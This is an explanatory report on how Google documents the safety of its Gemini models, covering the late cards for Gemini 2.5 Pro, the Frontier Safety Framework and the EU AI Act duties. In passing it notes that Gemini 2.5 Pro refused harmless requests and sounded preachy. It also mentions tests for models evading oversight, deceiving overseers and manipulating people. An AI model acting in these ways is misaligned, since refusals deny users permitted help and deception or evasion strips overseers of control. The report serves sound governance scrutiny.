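# Safety documentation for Google's Gemini models before and after EU and Californian transparency duties

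## Google's safety documents and how to judge them

Google publishes safety documents about Gemini, the family of general-purpose AI models that its AI division, Google DeepMind, develops. In them, Google describes how it built a model, what the model can do, which dangers it tested for and what it found. Google did this voluntarily at first, but EU law has required documentation since August 2025 and Californian law since January 2026. The question is whether the documents became more complete and more timely once the law required them and, if so, whether the law was the reason.

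### Model cards, technical reports and framework reports

The model card is the shortest of Google's safety documents. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, defines the cards as "simple, structured overviews of how an advanced AI model was designed and evaluated". Google DeepMind's eight-page *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), one of the fuller examples, covers the model's inputs and outputs, its architecture in outline, the kinds of training data, the hardware, the products that include the model, benchmark scores, intended uses and known limits.

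Two parts of that card deal with safety. The first gives the results of automated tests for ordinary harmful content, such as hate speech and harassment, but only as changes from an earlier model. The change for text answers is -10.4%, an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the card has no figure for how often either model broke the rules. The second part is a table of severe risks, with a verdict and a sentence or two of findings for each. Some cards omit these findings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), published that April, lists severe-risk tests among the company's checks but gives no results.

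A technical report is longer and covers a whole model family. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) likens these reports to academic papers on a model's capabilities, limitations and benchmark performance. Google publishes one per family, not necessarily at launch. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025), updated on 9 May, scheduled the next technical report for after the 2.5 series became generally available.

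A framework report gives the full results of testing one model under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's published rules for severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes, for each risk, how harm could occur, the tests and their results, and what outside testers found.

Model cards can leave out most of the evidence for a safety finding. The Gemini 3 Pro card has one sentence on harmful manipulation, which states that the model manipulates people better than a baseline without AI but no better than earlier models. According to the framework report, this finding rests on a study of 610 people whom Google recruited online. Some of them talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Google then compared how far the two groups'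 opinions moved and how willing they were to donate to a cause or sign a petition. Readers can't assess this design from the card alone, so they have to take its conclusion on trust unless they also read the report.

Google has since renamed the document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) serves the same purpose and puts a chapter on safeguards before the test results.

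### Release stages

Google assigns each release a stage, such as experimental, preview or stable. In its developer documentation from mid-2026, Google said it used experimental models to gather feedback, and that they were typically unsuitable for finished products and subject to tighter usage limits. Developers may build products on a preview model, usually for a fee, and get at least two weeks' notice before Google withdraws it. A stable model usually does not change, and this stage is roughly what Google elsewhere calls general availability.

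These labels concern reliability and notice periods, and an outsider can learn little from them about how many people can use a model. In early 2025 Google opened its experimental models to "all users" of its programming interface, while reserving the right to swap one for another without warning. A model can also remain a preview for its whole life. The mid-2026 list shows Gemini 3 Pro only as a preview, which Google had already shut down. If Google promises a document when a model becomes generally available, that promise never requires one for a model that stays in preview.

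Google also gives some models to selected users first. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* on 30 September that the company was introducing Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google published version 1.0 of the framework on 17 May 2024, version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The current text, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers four risk domains:

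- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks
- help with cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation, where someone misuses a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour
- machine learning research and misalignment, where models speed up or automate AI development, or undermine human control

The framework centers on critical capability levels (CCLs), levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each CCL by identifying the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm and the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. For example, a model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

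Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release. It compares the results with an alert threshold, and crossing that threshold means a model may reach a CCL before the next assessment. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the cyber threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. Google DeepMind then looked at preliminary results from 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack. The model finished none of them, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the CCL. Crossing an alert threshold therefore leads to closer analysis and a response plan but does not block a release.

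It is unclear how much warning the thresholds give. In the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that it set them "significantly below the actual CCLs". The glossary of version 3.1 puts them "marginally earlier than our CCLs". The wording alone does not show whether the safety margin shrank.

When the evidence does not settle whether a model has reached a CCL, Google classes the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN level, but decided after further analysis that it had not.

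Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels (TCLs), which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that Google updated in April 2026, the company's security and safety executives Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented TCLs as a way to catch less extreme risks sooner. Unlike an alert threshold, which warns that a CCL may be near, a TCL is a level of danger in its own right, and a model that reaches one must go through its own risk assessment.

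So far there are two TCLs. The CBRN one has almost the same definition as the CBRN CCL, but with "significant" harm in place of "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a staff member of GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, objects that Google does not explain how the two differ in practice. The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own setting and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The paper calls this definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would determine whether a model has reached the level.

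The stealth level has nearly the same definition as "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1" in the Gemini 3 Pro report, which is a CCL. A model with these abilities would have reached a critical level in November 2025 but would now reach only a tracked one. However, Google treated the old level as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, whereas the TCL has such criteria.

The CBRN level also changed. Under version 2.0, the test was whether a model could significantly help a poorly resourced actor towards a mass casualty event. Version 3.0 replaced this with additional expected harm at severe scale, from actors with low to medium resources. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the old alert threshold. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the revised one, which Google DeepMind described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". That may well be right, but "CCL not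 reached" may refer to different standards in different reports.

Two further provisions affect what the public can read. Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL or TCL. In the section on disclosure, Google DeepMind commits only to "aim to share" information with governments if a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It does not promise there to publish test results. The closest it comes to such a promise is a web page where it tells readers that they can find full results in its safety reports and summaries in its model cards.

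### What Google promised before the laws

Google was, however, among the companies that made public commitments on 21 July 2023, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records their promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to include the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market were within scope. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

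The Group of Seven (G7) leaders agreed a code of conduct on 30 October 2023, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls for "publishing transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases" and for keeping those reports up to date. Unlike the White House commitments, it is not limited to models beyond the existing frontier. Google also committed to this code.

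Google joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their risk management, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to share more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

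None of these texts sets a deadline for reports on individual models, though the Seoul signatories each agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, in France. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported critics' charge that Google had broken its promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company called "inaccurate" in a statement to Fortune. It is hard to prove either side wrong because the promises don't specify a number of days or define words such as "significant" and "meaningful". Comparing documents across several years requires a more precise standard.

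### Measuring timeliness and completeness

Timeliness here means the number of days from first outside access to the publication of each document. First outside access is the first day anyone outside Google, other than a hired tester, could use the model, whatever Google called the release. This includes experimental releases and releases to a few cybersecurity partners.

This is stricter than Google's own promises. The White House text concerns public releases, so a delay counted from partner access does not by itself break a promise. A small private release may also carry much less risk than a public one, as Google argues in the framework. But Google chooses the stage names, and counting from general availability would make a document look prompt even if the public had been using the model for months. For a staged release, it makes sense to give the date of public access as well.

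I judge a model card's timeliness by when Google published the first version, and count material added later from the day it appears. However, the Gemini 3 Pro card gives only a month, and Google's index has a single column for when it published or updated a card. For Gemini 4 Argon, the index gives the date of an update, 13 October 2026, but not the date of the first version.

Completeness is a checklist of seven items.

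| Item | What an outsider should be able to find |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Whether Google tested the released model or an earlier version |
| Methods | The tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the basis of comparison |
| Results | Scores or detailed findings for each risk domain, beyond a verdict |
| Thresholds | The CCLs, TCLs and alert thresholds that applied, and which ones the model reached |
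| Safeguards | The protections in place at release, with evidence of how well they work |
| Named outside testers | Who tested the model independently, and what they found |
| Reasons for release | Why Google judged the remaining risk acceptable |

The list records only whether information is present, so it cannot show that a test was good. A long document can still omit several items.

Two of the items, the version tested and the testers' names, are easy to overlook. The version matters because Google often tests a model before it has finished training it. Outside testers examined what Google DeepMind called "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, and readers must rely on the company's statement that the final version was not materially more capable. Naming the testers lets readers question them, or at least judge their independence. The Gemini 3 Pro report identifies most of them only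 as "third party evaluator(s)". It names Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a laboratory trial, but the Gemini model in that trial was 2.5 Pro.

Google needs only one sentence to explain the release of a model that has reached no CCL or TCL, because the framework defines that model's risk as acceptable. The reasons matter much more once a model has reached one. For a misuse risk such as cyber attacks, version 3.1 allows Google to consider what rival models already offer. If they are as capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger. It could then release a model with weaker protections because a competitor's were weak, and outsiders could see this only if a document gave the reasons for release.

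## Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety documents in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without any safety document. It published the first model card 22 days after the release, the first severe-risk results after about five weeks, and the technical report after twelve weeks. By then, Google had released two newer versions of the model.

### Releases and documents from March to June

In the post *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), introduced the model as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental". Developers could use it on the day of the post in Google AI Studio, a website for testing and building with Google's models, and paying subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. The post gives benchmark scores at length but does not mention safety testing.

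According to the post, the model also entered in first place on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes on their answers, so some people outside Google had probably tried it before 25 March. Google doesn't say when, so the delays below, counted from 25 March, are minimums.

Within days, Google opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Google then added a paid "public preview", which its *Release notes* for developers date to 4 April. The preview had higher usage limits, while the experimental version stayed free, according to Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

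| Date in 2025 | Release or document | Days since 25 March |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental release | 0 |
| 4 April | Paid public preview | 10 |
| 16 April | First model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Card updated with severe-risk results | 34 |
| 9 May | Card updated again for a newer version | 45 |
| 17 June | General availability and technical report | 84 |

Google's pages support every date except 28 April, because each revision of the card shows only its own date. The 28 April date comes from TIME and from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. The May card is consistent with that date, since Google marked several passages in it as updates or corrections to earlier results.

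The technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came months after the model's experimental release. Google's head of product for Gemini, Doshi (2025), announced general availability on 17 June in *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* and pointed readers to the report in the same post. This conflicts with Nolan (2025), who wrote in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that a longer report seemed to have appeared in late June, months after the full version.

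General availability did not bring a new model either. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) noted in *Gemini 2.5*, a post for developers, that the stable version was unchanged from the 5 June preview, so anyone using that preview had the final model 12 days before general availability.

### What the first card left out

The 16 April model card describes Gemini 2.5 Pro's inputs, training data, hardware and benchmark scores. Its safety results come from five automated tests and are all given as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google DeepMind wrote, under known safety limitations, that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

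The card mentions the Frontier Safety Framework in a single bullet point, as one of several kinds of evaluation, and gives no results from it. Readers in April could learn that the model was preachy, but not whether it could help someone carry out a cyber attack. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". The card also lists red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but Google published no findings. The card does not mention testers from outside Google.

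The later updates filled many of the gaps, as the seven-item checklist shows.

| Item | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Named for the benchmarks | Named, with results for two versions |
| Methods | Types of test only | Described for each severe-risk domain |
| Results | None for severe risks | Given for each domain |
| Thresholds | None | CCLs defined; one alert threshold reached |
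| Safeguards | General list, no evidence | Same list, plus a response plan for cyber risks |
| Named outside testers | None | None |
| Reasons for release | None | No CCL reached |

The most important new finding was Google's judgement that the model had crossed the alert threshold for helping cyber attackers. Google tested the model on hacking challenges from an outside vendor, covering skills such as reconnaissance and staying hidden. The March version solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. A model would reach the CCL itself by cutting the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, and Google DeepMind thought a revised model might do so within a few months. The company said it was testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. By 28 April, Google had been offering this model to the public for 34 days.

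Some other results are hard to interpret. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, Google corrected the model's average score to 0.73, where 1 matches a good human-written solution. Elsewhere in the same card, Google still rates the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance and does not explain how the two figures relate.

The scores for ordinary harmful content also changed. In April, Google reported that the March version broke its rules for text 3.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, it reported a gap of 7.0 points for the same two models. For questions about images, the improvement shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8. Google had revised its tests and warned that old and new results were not comparable. The size of the changes suggests that these scores depend heavily on how Google builds the tests.

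The updated card mentions "third party external testers" for CBRN risks but gives only Google's own results. This omission matters most for chemical weapons, because Google's experts did not assess the model's answers to open-ended chemistry questions and the company pointed to the outside testers for that subject. The card therefore includes multiple-choice chemistry scores but no expert judgement of what the model could do.

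### When Google tested the model

It is unclear whether Google ran the framework's severe-risk tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn, in a statement first sent on 2 April, that internal development and assurance evaluations had taken place before release, but did not mention the framework tests. The April card lists the framework tests among evaluations "held prior to release". The May card omits those words and describes the framework tests separately.

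In the May card, Google also gave a different reason for confidence. Tests of Gemini 2.0 had led it to think 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. Google tested models at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability. If a model stayed below an alert threshold, the company assumed that models it developed before the next round of tests would stay below the CCL. It could therefore have released 2.5 Pro based on the older results and tested it afterwards. The changed wording may also be ordinary editing.

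Outsiders had little chance to check the older results because Google had documented the 2.0 models no better. Like 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had no model card until April 2025, and its card contains no severe-risk results. Google also did not publish a technical report of their own for the 2.0 models. The technical reference links in the April card for 2.5 Pro still lead to the Gemini 1.5 report.

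Google did not cover 2.0 Flash until June, in the technical report on the next family, the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The report also covers 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. It adds detail on how architectural changes improved performance and includes results from the cyber challenges, some of which Google later made harder. According to PauseAI, Google did not name the outside testers in the report or say whether governments took part.

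### The critics' case

Criticism began within days of the release. The weekly AI newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". It argued that transparency is the only way to enforce good practice when companies regulate themselves, and that without a model card nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model at all. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. Google was presenting 2.5 Pro as better than those models, so knowing what it could do was urgent.

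Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into safety later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Bankston thought results might be missing because Google had not finished its tests, or because it had decided to withhold results until it had released the model to all users.

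Google published the severe-risk results seven weeks before general availability, which is evidence against a policy of waiting until then. Unfinished tests would better explain the delay, though Google may only have needed time to write up results it already had.

Bankston also objected to Google's plan to publish a full report only once per model family. Companies often fine-tune a model, or train it further for a purpose such as coding, and the new version can behave quite differently. Yet for the May version of 2.5 Pro, Google repeated only some of its cyber tests and relied on the March version's results for the other severe risks.

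Other companies also published late. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, according to TIME, and xAI had still published none for Grok 4, which it released in July.

The dispute reached politicians that summer. PauseAI had called a protest for 30 June in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. On 29 August its British branch released an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The online version, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now has 63 signatories and is addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. They argued that a model anyone on the internet can use counts as deployed, whatever its label. They asked Google to:

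- adopt that definition of deployment
- publish a timetable for future safety reports
- identify the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release, and when they did their tests

The letter gives an incomplete account of what Google had published. It says the first model card came a month after the release, although the gap was 22 days, and it omits the severe-risk results and the technical report. Its complaint about outside testers is better supported. Google identified some of them only in reply to TIME, about five months after the release. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had received the model only after the public release.

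### Google's defence and the wording of its promises

According to TIME, Doshi told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had already tested the model for safety but had not published a card because the release was experimental. Doshi said such releases were meant to be limited, so that Google could gather feedback and improve the model, and that Google would publish a card at the production launch. Google also told Fortune that it would publish a fuller technical report when the 2.5 family was generally available. In August, it maintained that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

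Google kept to that timetable. It published the card 62 days before general availability and had the technical report ready on the day of general availability. None of its earlier promises set a deadline for such documents, so the delay alone did not break an explicit promise.

The experimental label is a weaker defence, because neither the White House promise nor the G7 code makes an exception for experimental releases. The release was also hardly limited, since it was open to hundreds of millions of free users. Kavukcuoglu had written in March that pricing would allow "scaled production use", and Google introduced pricing on 4 April, 12 days before it published the model card.

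In a footnote to the May card, Google DeepMind explained that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The April card therefore described the same model that Google had considered too experimental to need a card two weeks earlier.

The White House promise applied only to models more powerful overall than anything on the market. Google had advertised 2.5 Pro as state of the art across a wide range of benchmarks, which would make it difficult to argue that the model was exempt. The benchmark table in the April card offers some support for that argument, since Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than 2.5 Pro on a software engineering test (70.3% to 63.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored higher on a test of factual knowledge.

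The April card is also incomplete, covering only part of what the White House text called for. It lists limitations and some safety scores, but it does not discuss bias or give results from red teaming or on dangerous capabilities. Google had promised the dangerous capability results only as far as it could responsibly disclose them, but it published them 12 days later, so secrecy can hardly have been the reason for leaving them out.

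Google's position is weakest on the Seoul promise to explain how outsiders, if any, help assess risks. The April card does not mention outsiders, and the May card does not say who they were or what they found. PauseAI considers this an explicit violation because Google did not state whether governments were involved. That goes a little too far, since the promise sets no deadline and does not require names. Still, the two cards do not explain how outsiders took part, except that they tested for CBRN risks.

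The signatories also promised to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". That qualifier makes it hard to call the UK institute's late access a breach, although an outside test cannot inform a release decision the company has already made.

### The Gemini 2.5 Deep Think card

Google published more at the outset for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that explores several hypotheses in parallel. Its 20-page card of 1 August has severe-risk results for every domain. *Gemini 2.5*, a post from Google's 2025 developer conference, had described Deep Think as an experimental mode for highly complex mathematics and coding, but this time the experimental label did not delay the documentation.

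The card does not include the date when outsiders first had access, so readers cannot calculate the exact delay from it. But Google DeepMind wrote in it that "we are releasing" the model with a set of safeguards, which suggests that the card accompanied the launch. The EU's documentation duties began to apply the next day. The law may explain the better timing, but Google's framework already called for an internal review of the safeguards before launch, so Google had to prepare much of this material anyway.

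Google ran a full set of severe-risk tests because Deep Think differed so much from earlier 2.5 Pro models. For CBRN risks, eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios, then estimated how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of an attack.

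Largely because of this exercise, Google concluded that the model had crossed the CBRN alert threshold. Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, and it released Deep Think with extra safeguards while it continued its assessment.

The safeguards include measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers. An automated system also reviews past usage and flags possible misuse for human reviewers, and Google can disable the accounts of people who abuse the model. Before launch, the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable.

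Google did not publish the safety case. The card states that red teams tried to get around the safeguards, but it has no figures on how often they succeeded. Google withheld details of the attack scenarios to prevent misuse, which is reasonable, but an overall success rate would help an attacker much less.

Google had tested a preliminary version that differed slightly from the one it released, but it believed the differences did not affect its conclusions. The outside testers' CBRN and cyber results were interim, and their tests for deceptive alignment, meaning a model's ability to deceive its overseers and evade control, were still under way. As in the earlier cards, Google did not name these testers.

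## What EU rules have required since August 2025

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required companies to document their general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Unlike Google's earlier promises, the rules set deadlines for some of the documents, but most of the information goes to regulators or other companies, not the public.

The duties come from the EU AI Act, which is binding, and the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission. Google signed it in 2025, as the company's Massin (2026) noted in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. Under the Act's main documentation rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a company that does not follow the Code must show in some other way that it complies.

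| Document | Source of the duty | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Act | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| Information for companies that build on the model | AI Act | Those companies | Once the model is on the market |
| Public summary of training content | AI Act | Everyone | By the time the model goes on the EU market |
| Model Report | Code of Practice | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with a possible delay of 15 business days |

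### Documentation for regulators and developers

Google must keep the technical documentation ready but has to provide it only on request, either to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. *Annex XI*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that part of the Act, lists the minimum contents. These include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training process, the origin of the data, and the computing power and energy used in training. For the most advanced models, the documentation must also describe evaluations and adversarial tests. Google's model cards are less detailed. For example, they name the hardware but not the number of parameters.

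The Code's Transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published that July, requires signatories to have this documentation complete when they place a model on the market. It should therefore exist at launch even if nobody asks for it. Signatories must also keep old versions for ten years.

Companies that build products on Gemini receive less information, but they need enough to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers matters such as inputs and outputs, acceptable uses, instructions for integrating the model, and the type and origin of the training data. Google may protect its trade secrets. If these companies need more information, signatories should normally supply it within 14 days.

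Google can meet part of this duty with public documents. The Gemini 3 Pro card, for instance, directs developers to technical instructions and terms of service. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing more of their documentation but does not require it.

### The contents of the Model Report

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. It does not mention a Model Report. A model has systemic risk if, among other things, its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to a recital in *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant part of the Act. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. Google would find it hard to argue that its flagship Gemini models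 fall outside the definition.

The Code turns these general duties into a report with prescribed contents. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) names four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN attacks, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. These closely match the four domains in Google's Frontier Safety Framework, so Google can use much of the same testing for both.

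A Model Report describes the model's architecture, capabilities, training and expected uses, including any use in developing other AI models. It also explains how the model differs from the company's earlier models. If the company plans several versions, it must explain how their risks and safeguards differ. The company must also supply the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question) and the rules it wants the model to follow, including the topics on which the model should refuse to help.

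The company then has to justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, state its safety margins and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also describes how it decided to release the model and whether outsiders influenced that decision. Google's unpublished safety case for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is the kind of argument that would belong here.

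For the risk analysis, the company provides all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks. It describes the tasks, the scoring and how it drew out the model's full abilities, and compares the scores with human performance where it can. It estimates the risks with and without safeguards. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use these samples to check whether a poor score reflects a weak model or a badly designed test. Outsiders could not check this from the scores in Google's cards.

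The description of safeguards covers how they work and what their limitations are. It includes security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and what new safeguards it plans.

The Code requires a signatory to have its model evaluated by outsiders unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The signatory must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must justify that. The AI Office should therefore learn who tested a model even when Google's public report doesn't name them.

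The report must also cover developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a new architecture that makes powerful models much cheaper to train, or a change that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to read. The second would affect safeguards that depend on monitoring this reasoning.

A complete Model Report would cover all seven items on the completeness checklist and go beyond the checklist on some of them, such as the raw samples and the conditions under which Google's reasons for release would no longer hold.

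### Deadlines, delays and updates

Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may redact passages only where national security law requires it. Signatories do not need the office's approval to release the model, and can do so before anyone there has read the report.

Under the Act, "placing on the market" means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The definition makes no exception for "experimental" or "preview" releases. It is less clear whether the definition covers access for a few selected partners, because a company could describe that access as testing rather than commercial supply.

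The Code permits a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must submit an interim report with its reasons for release and any wider changes in risk. The interim report does not have to include the full test results or the description of safeguards. For about three weeks, the office could therefore have the company's reasons for releasing a model but not most of the evidence behind them.

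If the Code had applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, this timetable would have required the company to send the AI Office a full Model Report by 15 April at the latest. Google published its first model card for the model on 16 April, without severe-risk results. But sending the Model Report on time would not by itself have given the public any information sooner.

A company must update the report when it has reason to think that its justification for release no longer holds. This can happen after a serious incident, or because further training or new tools have made the model more capable. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated version, again with a possible delay of up to 15 business days.

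The company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as a reference model. These rules are stricter than Google's practice in May 2025, when it repeated only some of its severe-risk tests for a new version of 2.5 Pro. But Google could still rely on older results if it showed that the new version did not undermine them.

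### What signatories must publish about risk

The Code's separate measure on public transparency requires much less. Signatories need to publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safeguards. The measure also covers summaries of signatories' safety frameworks.

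Companies may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish the random samples, the reasons for release or the names of outside testers. A summary could therefore satisfy the measure by outlining only two of the seven checklist items.

The measure also sets no deadline for publication. The Model Report deadline applies to delivery to the AI Office, so a company could send the full report on time and publish its summary weeks later. A long delay would be hard to justify if publication is necessary to reduce a risk, but the Code sets no maximum delay.

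A company need not publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it already understands. Broadly, it must find that the new model has no materially different way to cause severe harm, no higher scores on relevant benchmarks and no other known difference that could increase the risk. This exemption could apply to a smaller or cheaper version of an existing Gemini model, though a version with new abilities would be less likely to qualify.

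### Models from before August 2025

The Act will apply only from 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, as the European Commission confirms in its answers to common questions. This later deadline covers Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also covers Gemini 2.5 Deep Think if that model went on sale in the EU on 1 August 2025, the date of its model card.

Google therefore broke no EU documentation rule when it documented 2.5 Pro late. If it withdraws the model before August 2027, it may never have to produce the documents EU rules require. The exemption depends on each model's release date, not its family name, so a later model called Gemini 2.5 is not automatically exempt.

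The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act, but it did not change the documentation duties, the annexes that list what the documentation must contain or the 2027 deadline for older models. It postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

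It did change how the EU oversees codes of practice. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the Act's duties, after taking account of the opinion of a board of national representatives. The AI Office and the board previously did this. The new wording also omits the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU. The Model Report thus remains a commitment for companies that sign the Code.

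### Google's summary of Gemini's training data

The Act itself requires companies to make only one document public, the summary of training content. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and it does not cover dangerous capabilities or safety tests. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must include and requires companies to publish it by the time the model enters the EU market.

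Google missed that date for Gemini 3 Pro by more than seven months. According to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the model went on the EU market in November 2025, but the first version of the summary is dated 2 July 2026. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only a brief description of the data in the model card. Google still had not published a summary in March 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

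Many other companies were late too. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), found only five summaries from any company by 12 January. Open Future, a think tank, suggested that companies were delaying because the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. Google published its summary a month before then, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

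According to the summary, Google trains its models on users' chats in the Gemini apps, subject to its terms and to consent where the law requires it. Google also obtained private datasets on subjects such as mathematics and scientific reasoning. The summary includes information about Google-Extended, a setting that lets website owners keep their content out of the training of certain Gemini models. Maynard's *EU AI Act*, which compares several companies' summaries, reports that Google ticked the largest size band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

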